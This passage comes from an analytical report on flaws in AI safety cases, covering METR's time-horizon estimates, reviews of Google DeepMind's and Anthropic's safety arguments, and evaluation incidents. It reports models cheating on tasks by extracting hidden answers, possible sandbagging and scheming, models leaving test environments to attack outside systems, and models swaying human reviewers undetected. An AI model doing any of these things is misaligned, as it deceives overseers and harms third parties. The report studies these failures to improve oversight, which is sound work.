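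After this discovery, METR examined other choices in the calculation. These choices made the most difference for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

| Method | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 hours |
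| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes, very uncertain |

In the second row, better results produce a lower estimate, which makes the curve a doubtful description of the model's ability. The curve flattens to fit Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks, and the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours to lower the curve at the other end. Even so, METR found that this curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as most alternatives.

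None of the methods in the table is plainly wrong, so developers could not use a checklist to pick the right one. METR reports that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published margins of error, which often run from half the estimate to double it. The 20% correction is small by comparison, though it could still matter to a safety case that relied on a model being just under a threshold. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the calculation. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR said in its January announcement of the current task set that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

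In a January note on the limitations of METR's time-horizon measure, one of its main creators warned that many people overstate its precision. He also stressed that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. A developer that confused the two in a safety case could quote METR's figure correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

### Three estimates for one model

In June, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

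| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. The difference depends on how METR counts cheating when it judges whether a model can do a task. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

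METR did not consider any of the figures robust, so it did not make a conceptual error here. A developer would make one if it quoted 11.3 hours as the model's ability without justifying the rule behind the figure. METR had adopted the rule in advance, which prevents anyone from choosing a convenient answer afterwards, but a rule that worked for models that cheated less may not suit one that cheats often.

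METR found the cheating because it routinely looks for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it searches the records by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people then check the suspicious attempts. A checklist could require evaluators to repeat the calculation under each rule. This would show how the estimates differ but not settle which rule to use, and any cheating that METR missed would still count as success in all three estimates.

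METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The trend is reasonable evidence about an ordinary new model, but it is weakest for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind that is most important for a safety test to catch.

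METR also lost confidence in its randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. It explained in its *Progress Report* (2026) that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The raw results therefore probably understated the benefit of AI. Relying on them would have been a modelling error, since the people and tasks in the trial no longer represented ordinary work. Adding "Who declined, and why?" to a checklist could help evaluators notice this problem in future trials.

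### Tests with an open internet connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment operated by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the environment had a live connection.

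One error was the wrong setting, which was a slip if an employee meant to close the connection but selected the wrong option, or a lapse if he forgot to close it. But Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which suggests that people did what they intended and were wrong about what the other side had arranged. That would make it an error of judgement, though the public account doesn't confirm this.

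The other error was assuming, without testing, that the environment was isolated. This modelling error undermined the conclusion that the tests were safe to run. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent misuse so that it could measure what the models could do, which it says is safe only if the environment contains the models. If someone had tried to connect to an outside address before the tests began, the wrong setting would have caused only a delay.

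Anthropic observes that a test with only fictional targets can appear low-risk, which may have made such a check seem unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide effort to improve security, begun in April, had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

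Anthropic discovered the incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days later and by the next day had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of records after the tests. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Testing the connection is far more efficient because it can reveal an open path before a model uses it.

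A checklist would therefore have caught the wrong setting if it had required staff to test the connection rather than just confirm that the environment was isolated. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling models that they have no access. That instruction still makes sense if someone gets the setting wrong.

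In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, it considered them failures of both kinds. Its preliminary view was that the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Closing the connection fixes the operational failure but doesn't support a safety case's argument that the models are disinclined to cause harm.

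### Errors in training and monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning during training might teach a model to hide what it is thinking, so developers try to avoid doing this.

Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second such incident at the company. According to an article on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's August risk report estimates that the same thing happened in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, and sets a target of below 0.1%.

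Anthropic traced the problem to several wrong settings in its training software. These may have been slips or lapses, since the staff knew the rule and meant to follow it. If they assumed after the first incident that they had found every such fault, that was an error of judgement. Software could automatically check for and block any reward calculation that includes the model's reasoning.

The effect on Anthropic's safety argument was limited because, as Redwood Research notes, the company's risk report did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI made the same error with some of its models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear sign that these models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during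 RL”*, Redwood Research's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

Anthropic also discovered that its filters for blocking requests for help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, as Constantin reports. The company found no evidence of misuse, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the gap led it to judge the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably than before.

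Someone may have forgotten to connect the filters, or wrongly believed that they already covered contractors. Either way, the earlier risk assessment contained a modelling error, because it described protections that were partly missing. This hidden failure, like a flat spare tyre, lasted eleven months. A harmless test request could have revealed it, but staff would have needed a complete list of the routes to the model. A person who forgot about the contractors when connecting the filters could forget them again when writing that list.

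Some mistakes happened because people overruled a procedure that had worked. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. A checklist item requiring a person to review each warning would not have caught this error of judgement, because people had already reviewed the warnings. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The reviewers were also short of time because, by spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During a month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

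Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, acknowledged errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The first incident in Irregular's environment happened that month and involved other models. Neither company knew about the open connection until July.

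## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases?

An outside reviewer may notice a belief that everyone inside a company takes for granted, though the Nimrod's independent adviser missed the same fire risks as everyone else. Two groups have published detailed reviews of AI developers' safety arguments. One worked almost entirely from public documents, and the other, METR, read confidential material and questioned the developer's staff.

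### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed it for about one day a week over three months. The team knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, but some members had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified the case's top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper records no reply.

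Google DeepMind made an inability argument in two parts:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of both.

If both parts are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers praised the clear structure and the thoughtful tests, which Google DeepMind had released for others to use. They also thought the company was unusually open about possible defeaters. Arguing from inability let the company avoid the harder task of proving that the model had good intentions.

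The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases that requires a documented search for defeaters. They first read the case separately, then divided the work of checking its logic, looking for other routes to harm and weighing the evidence. Robin Bloomfield, who developed Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby, co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of the method.

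### Missing definitions and descriptions

The reviewers found gaps in almost all the parts of the case that set its scope. The last column of the table is based on this report's distinction between modelling and conceptual errors.

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found | Type of error, if it is one |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "severe harm" | Examples, but no threshold | Conceptual |
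| A top-level claim that matches the argument | A claim about all severe harm, with an argument only about scheming | Conceptual |
| A description of the system | Nothing on whether it includes the tools, memory and other software around the model | Modelling |
| A description of where people would use it | "Internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google | Modelling |
| A period of validity | About four months for the model's immediate successors, with no measurable condition for ending it sooner | Modelling |
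| Evidence that oversight stops humans from causing severe harm | A short paragraph of general reasoning | Modelling |
| Evidence that severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Sources that show awareness matters, but not how much a model needs | Conceptual |

Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that a developer must still say what scale of harm its safety case covers. To continue their review, they chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

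The missing description of the system affects what the test results mean. Google DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but staff would use it with software that gives it instructions, stores its memories and connects it to tools. A model that knows little about its surroundings could learn about them from this software. The reviewers' own description of the system has eleven components, and the tests covered only one of them, the language model.

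Where the model is used matters because Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A faulty change to one of these products could affect billions of people, while the same model might do much less damage if only a small research team used it.

The period of validity is a problem because Google DeepMind's argument relied on the model lacking some abilities that the company was trying to improve. Situational awareness and the planning that stealth requires both make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the company to say in advance which test results or changes to the model would invalidate the case.

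Two of the sources were supposed to show that severe harm requires situational awareness. One describes how a model might deceive its developers during training. It supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but does not specify a minimum level. The other also discusses harmful behaviour that requires no awareness, such as exploiting flaws in training rewards.

Some of these gaps may not be errors of judgement. Google DeepMind may have had a description of the system that it did not publish, or it may have meant the paper as research, which would not need every detail of a real deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. They judged it by the standard for such a decision, which is harsh if nobody used it that way. But the claims about oversight and awareness needed better support either way,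 because the conclusion depends on them.

On first reading, the reviewers also noticed that Google DeepMind had confused two kinds of argument, but they didn't pursue the issue. Google DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, but the model would need exceptional stealth only if people were watching it closely. The case is therefore partly a safeguards argument, and tests of the model cannot show whether the safeguards work.

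### Do the counter-examples succeed?

Google DeepMind's standard for stealth is based on the assumption that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the faulty changes got through the company's ordinary controls without any stealth.

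Knight Capital's loss does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold and involved no deaths or injuries. The CrowdStrike outage does meet the definition, so it refutes the premise if a loss of that size counts as severe. Google DeepMind left out its own definition, but it had elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and could reply that a computer outage falls short of this.

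Both incidents were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would intend the harm. Accidents show that a harmful change can pass review without anyone hiding it, but not that a saboteur could get a particular change through when they wanted to. A large company reviews so many changes that accidents can happen even if review misses only a few bad ones.

Suppose reviewers at a company miss 1% of harmful changes. A saboteur who submits 100 would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the chances are independent. A human employee would probably be fired long before the hundredth attempt. An AI system that writes much of a company's code might take longer to arouse suspicion if each attempt looked like an ordinary bug. Google DeepMind had itself noted that AI systems may have more opportunities for harm than humans and therefore need less stealth.

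The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders deliberately concealed unauthorised trades while under the bank's normal oversight. The loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. To keep its premise, Google DeepMind would have to argue that the trader was among the most skilled humans at stealth, or that the loss was not severe.

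The CrowdStrike example is therefore a good counter-example to the top-level claim as Google DeepMind worded it, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model and does not mention scheming. It gives a reason to doubt the narrower claim about scheming but does not refute it. The reviewers appropriately said only that the need for exceptional stealth "is not established".

The reviewers also recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model has neither stealth nor situational awareness. Showing that it lacks one is enough if severe harm requires both. But if a model could cause severe harm without much stealth, evidence that it lacked stealth would not be reassuring, and the company would have to rely on the evidence about situational awareness.

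### How strong was the evidence?

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities in Google DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

One reason was that the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests followed the same pattern, so the reviewers thought they were worth about three separate tests. A model could also fail for reasons other than a lack of situational awareness, such as giving up too early or using its tools badly. It might even fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that it could not rule this out.

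Failing a test can be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time and a model with it would fail them 60% of the time. Failing would then multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by only about 1.6, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%.

The reviewers did not publish such figures because they found the probabilities too subjective. Two of them had tried a formal method of weighing the evidence. They said it made them examine the tests from different angles, but its results "were not directly useful", and they recommend it only to teams with time to spare. The reviewers also gave up on estimating overall confidence in the case because too many defeaters remained unanswered.

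### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument for the opposite of the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their three counter-cases argue only that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm.

First, besides the tests' problems with overlap and sandbagging, the reviewers argue that no amount of testing from the outside can give enough assurance about a system that could cause severe harm. Safety engineers often want the probability of such a failure to be around one in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion independent, realistic trials without a failure. This argument is strong against anyone who claims such a low probability, but Google DeepMind had not stated one. It would also count against nearly every inability argument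 a developer could make today.

In the second, the reviewers challenge the comparison between overseeing an AI system and overseeing an employee. AI systems work faster and produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way at the same time. The people who check the work can become tired or too trusting. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models could sway human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The company had already listed several of these problems as defeaters but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

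In the third, the reviewers argue that a developer needs evidence about its organisation as well as its model. They point out that regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine do not accept product tests alone. A developer might change the model after testing it, run the tests on faulty equipment, or weaken its oversight under commercial pressure. The errors that AI companies disclosed in 2026 make this the most convincing of the three. Anthropic's models, for example, reached the internet from an environment that staff believed was closed.

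### What the review added and recommended

About half of the defeaters the reviewers listed had already appeared in Google DeepMind's own paper. The reviewers found many of the others when they first read the case individually, before the structured analysis began. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more. The later work produced the counter-examples, the analysis of overlapping tests and a better explanation of why the gaps mattered.

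The paper therefore shows that a small outside team can find serious problems, but gives little evidence that Assurance 2.0 helped the team find them. The team had studied the method the week before their first reading of the case, so it may have helped even during that reading. To test whether the method helped, researchers would need to give the same case to similar teams that use other methods.

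The reviewers' main recommendations for developers are about what to supply:

- The decision that the safety case supports, and the exact model and setting it covers.
- Definitions of the important terms, and descriptions of the system and its surroundings.
- The full design of the tests, including how the developer chose its thresholds and tried to prevent sandbagging.
- The developer's own list of hazards, its estimate of the remaining risk and its view of the weakest parts of the argument.
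- The changes or results that would make the safety case invalid.

They also want reviewers to be able to run tests and inspect records themselves where possible. If some material must stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. They recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

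The advice to reviewers is to form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's view or discussing it with colleagues, and to try to show that the system is unsafe, which counteracts the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. But a reviewer with this aim will probably find faults in any safety case, so a long list of faults is not enough to reject one. Somebody has to decide which faults could change the conclusion.

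### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it would make METR seriously disagree with the report's conclusion. METR did not rate any issue as critical in the final versions of its three reviews.

| Review | What METR could see | Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Main criticism |
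|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, an internal review, sample test data, answers to questions, one staff interview | Yes | The models might hide bad intentions or recognise tests without writing this down |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | The tests of alignment and the limits on the model's abilities were weak |
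| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Internal review, survey questions, summaries of internal monitoring | Yes, but only with evidence from elsewhere | A survey of 16 employees could not support the conclusion |

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that this had happened only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not know the answer when it asked, so a reviewer can expose an unsupported belief just by asking for the evidence behind it.

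METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify some other information, such as Anthropic's estimates of the computation used to train different models.

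Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marked METR's view of this claim as "Uncertain", because the model might recognise artificial tests and because several kinds of bad behaviour had appeared elsewhere. For example, METR found 19 attempts at cheating when it measured the model's time horizon, compared with five for the previous model, although its methods for the two were not identical.

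The other main objection was about an internal survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five at first gave answers suggesting that it could or probably would. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

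METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this survey more closely and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The reported result, that all five had changed their answers, was therefore wrong. METR's March review had repeated the error because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's account, and they discovered it only through further correspondence.

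The survey would have been weak evidence even with an accurate total. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 30%, they would all have chosen this answer, even though 30% is far from very low. Using such coarse answers to establish a very low risk was a conceptual error, and a larger survey with the same options would not have corrected it. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had passed a danger threshold, and METR thought this might encourage reassuring answers.

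METR found another conceptual error in the argument about what the threshold meant. Anthropic inferred that the danger was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. But AI progress could still accelerate dramatically without full automation, if models did all the engineering and experiments while humans chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Public use is reasonable evidence about what a model can do, because many people have an incentive to push it to its limits. It is weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour, and developers cannot have it before release. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

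A bad argument is a problem even when its conclusion is correct, because the developer may reuse the argument for a stronger model. A survey like Anthropic's could produce the same reassuring result for another model even if that result were false.

Anthropic improved its reports in response to the reviews. Between two versions of the 2025 review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and the number of minor issues from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic had addressed METR's criticisms. After Anthropic revised the first Opus 4.6 report, METR removed another two significant and six minor issues. However, METR does not say that the company changed a model or delayed a release as a result of the reviews.

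### The cost of a review

The Google DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of criticism. Such a review, spread over three months, would take up most of the four months for which the company expected its case to hold. The reviewers say regular contact could have saved time, because they would have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it.

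METR received the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 11 February 2026 and published its review on 12 March (METR, 2026). Its review of automated research took longer, from 6 March until publication on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then the model had been public for months, so neither review could inform the decision to release it. A developer that wants outsiders to find errors before release has to involve them while it is still writing the safety case, or delay the release until they finish.

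The two sets of reviews suggest that access helps reviewers find some errors more than others. Barrett's team could see from the text that "severe harm" had no definition and that the sources did not support the claims. METR needed answers from Anthropic to discover what it did about the survey and the training pressure. The comparison is rough because the teams reviewed different arguments from different companies.

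### How independent are the reviewers?

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic checked all three reviews before publication. In 2025 they had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. For the two reviews in 2026, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, but METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. The 2026 checks led METR to reword one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained its models.

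A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. METR's blunt criticism of the survey suggests that this veto had little effect, but METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information. Barrett and colleagues needed no such agreement because they had no confidential information to protect.

Developers can also decide whether to have an outside review at all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report. He thought the Trust should request one next time.

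### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out the reasons for such access. It comes from Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that wants to do this work itself. Reviewers who see only the final model may start too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. They also cannot check whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before a reviewer of a finished model would have seen anything.

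Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to carry out the promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October, and METR will publish its assessments of the risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

METR's team has six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people also reviewed the Google DeepMind case part-time and found serious problems, so a team this small can be useful if it concentrates on a few important claims, though it can't give assurance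 about everything the company does.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo recommends that evaluators concentrate on trying to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer, and publish the results. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

Accenture's independence is in more doubt than METR's. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.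 Anthropic is discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would pay for their own work. This would remove one conflict of interest, but they would still need Anthropic's permission to enter.

OpenAI said its November agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors fulfilled the voluntary accord that developers had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise from September. He feared that the company was abandoning that promise, but hoped the agreements would be a first step towards keeping it.

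A dispute in October shows why formal access may not be enough for outside reviewers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, reviewers depend on employees to tell them about unwritten assumptions, so fear of dismissal could make a review less effective even if the reviewers have every document.

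The companies can change or end these voluntary arrangements, but Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework could approve a case with a badly chosen threshold, just as the FAA's guidance allowed Boeing's assumption about pilots. To find errors of judgement, the auditor would also need the authority to question the framework.

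## How much should the chance of a flawed argument lower confidence in its conclusion?

A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, as METR believed of Anthropic's staff survey. But people who rely on a safety case usually don't know whether its argument is flawed, so they need to allow for the possibility. This allowance can be much larger than the stated risk when that risk is very small.

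### Why a tiny risk estimate can mislead

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall probability, a reader also has to consider what happens if it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that".

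Suppose a developer states a risk of 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a million, to the reader's estimate of the risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the possibility of a flaw.

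If the developer did more work within the same argument and lowered the stated risk to one in a billion, the total risk would fall only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would lower the total to about 6 in a million. Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million a year. If the risk given a flaw is one in 100, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 100,000 to meet that limit.

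The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed, because the reader has to judge the danger without relying on the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. Someone who calculates that Bob is very unlikely to win may have misunderstood how the lottery works. But even if the lottery is rigged, there is no reason to think it is rigged for Bob, so the estimate barely changes. In the developer's example, a reader who put the risk given a flaw at one in 10,000 would get a total risk of only 1.1 in a million. Two readers who agree on the chance of a flaw can therefore still disagree about how much it should change the risk estimate.

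Ord and colleagues answer three objections:

- A flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than stated. This is possible, but when the stated risk is close to zero, there is far more room for the true risk to be higher.
- The reasoning might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But there is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.
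- Their own argument might be flawed. They had revised a one in a billion estimate to one in a million. With a 90% chance that this revision is wrong and the original figure is right, the average is still about one in ten million, 100 times the original.

### How often arguments turn out to be flawed

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with a theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and calculate their paths. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the question:

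P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

People have made serious errors in the calculations, models and theories behind their arguments. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. The fault was in the theory of his time, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth.

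No reliable figures exist for how often risk assessments contain such errors, so Ord and colleagues use rough substitutes. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions miss many serious flaws, so the true rate is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the medicines they give. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying, though many of these would not have changed a paper's conclusion.

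For current AI safety cases, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks far too optimistic. METR's reviewers and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found significant weaknesses in every argument they examined. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, the total in the developer's example would be about one in 1,000 rather than 11 in a million.

An error can survive expert review. For example, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

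The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets would be around to consider the question. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion still held.

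Some physicists have given much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The article objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

### Adding up confidence across a case

A safety case has many claims, and a small doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked this out for a small part of a hypothetical case, using Assurance 2.0. (Barrett also led the later review of Google DeepMind's case.)

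The claim was that a developer would detect any new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Its three sub-claims were that monitoring would detect the attack within one day, that staff would update the safety case within five more, and that the company would shut the system down within another day. Each sub-claim depended on evidence and on a condition for trusting that evidence, such as a shutdown drill being realistic. The seventh component was a condition that the three steps would follow one another without delay.

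All seven components must hold. If they are independent, a reviewer can multiply the confidence in each. If every component has the same probability p, 95% confidence overall requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

The other method is to add up the doubts. A total doubt of 5% divided equally among seven components leaves about 0.7% for each, so each again needs about 99.3% confidence.

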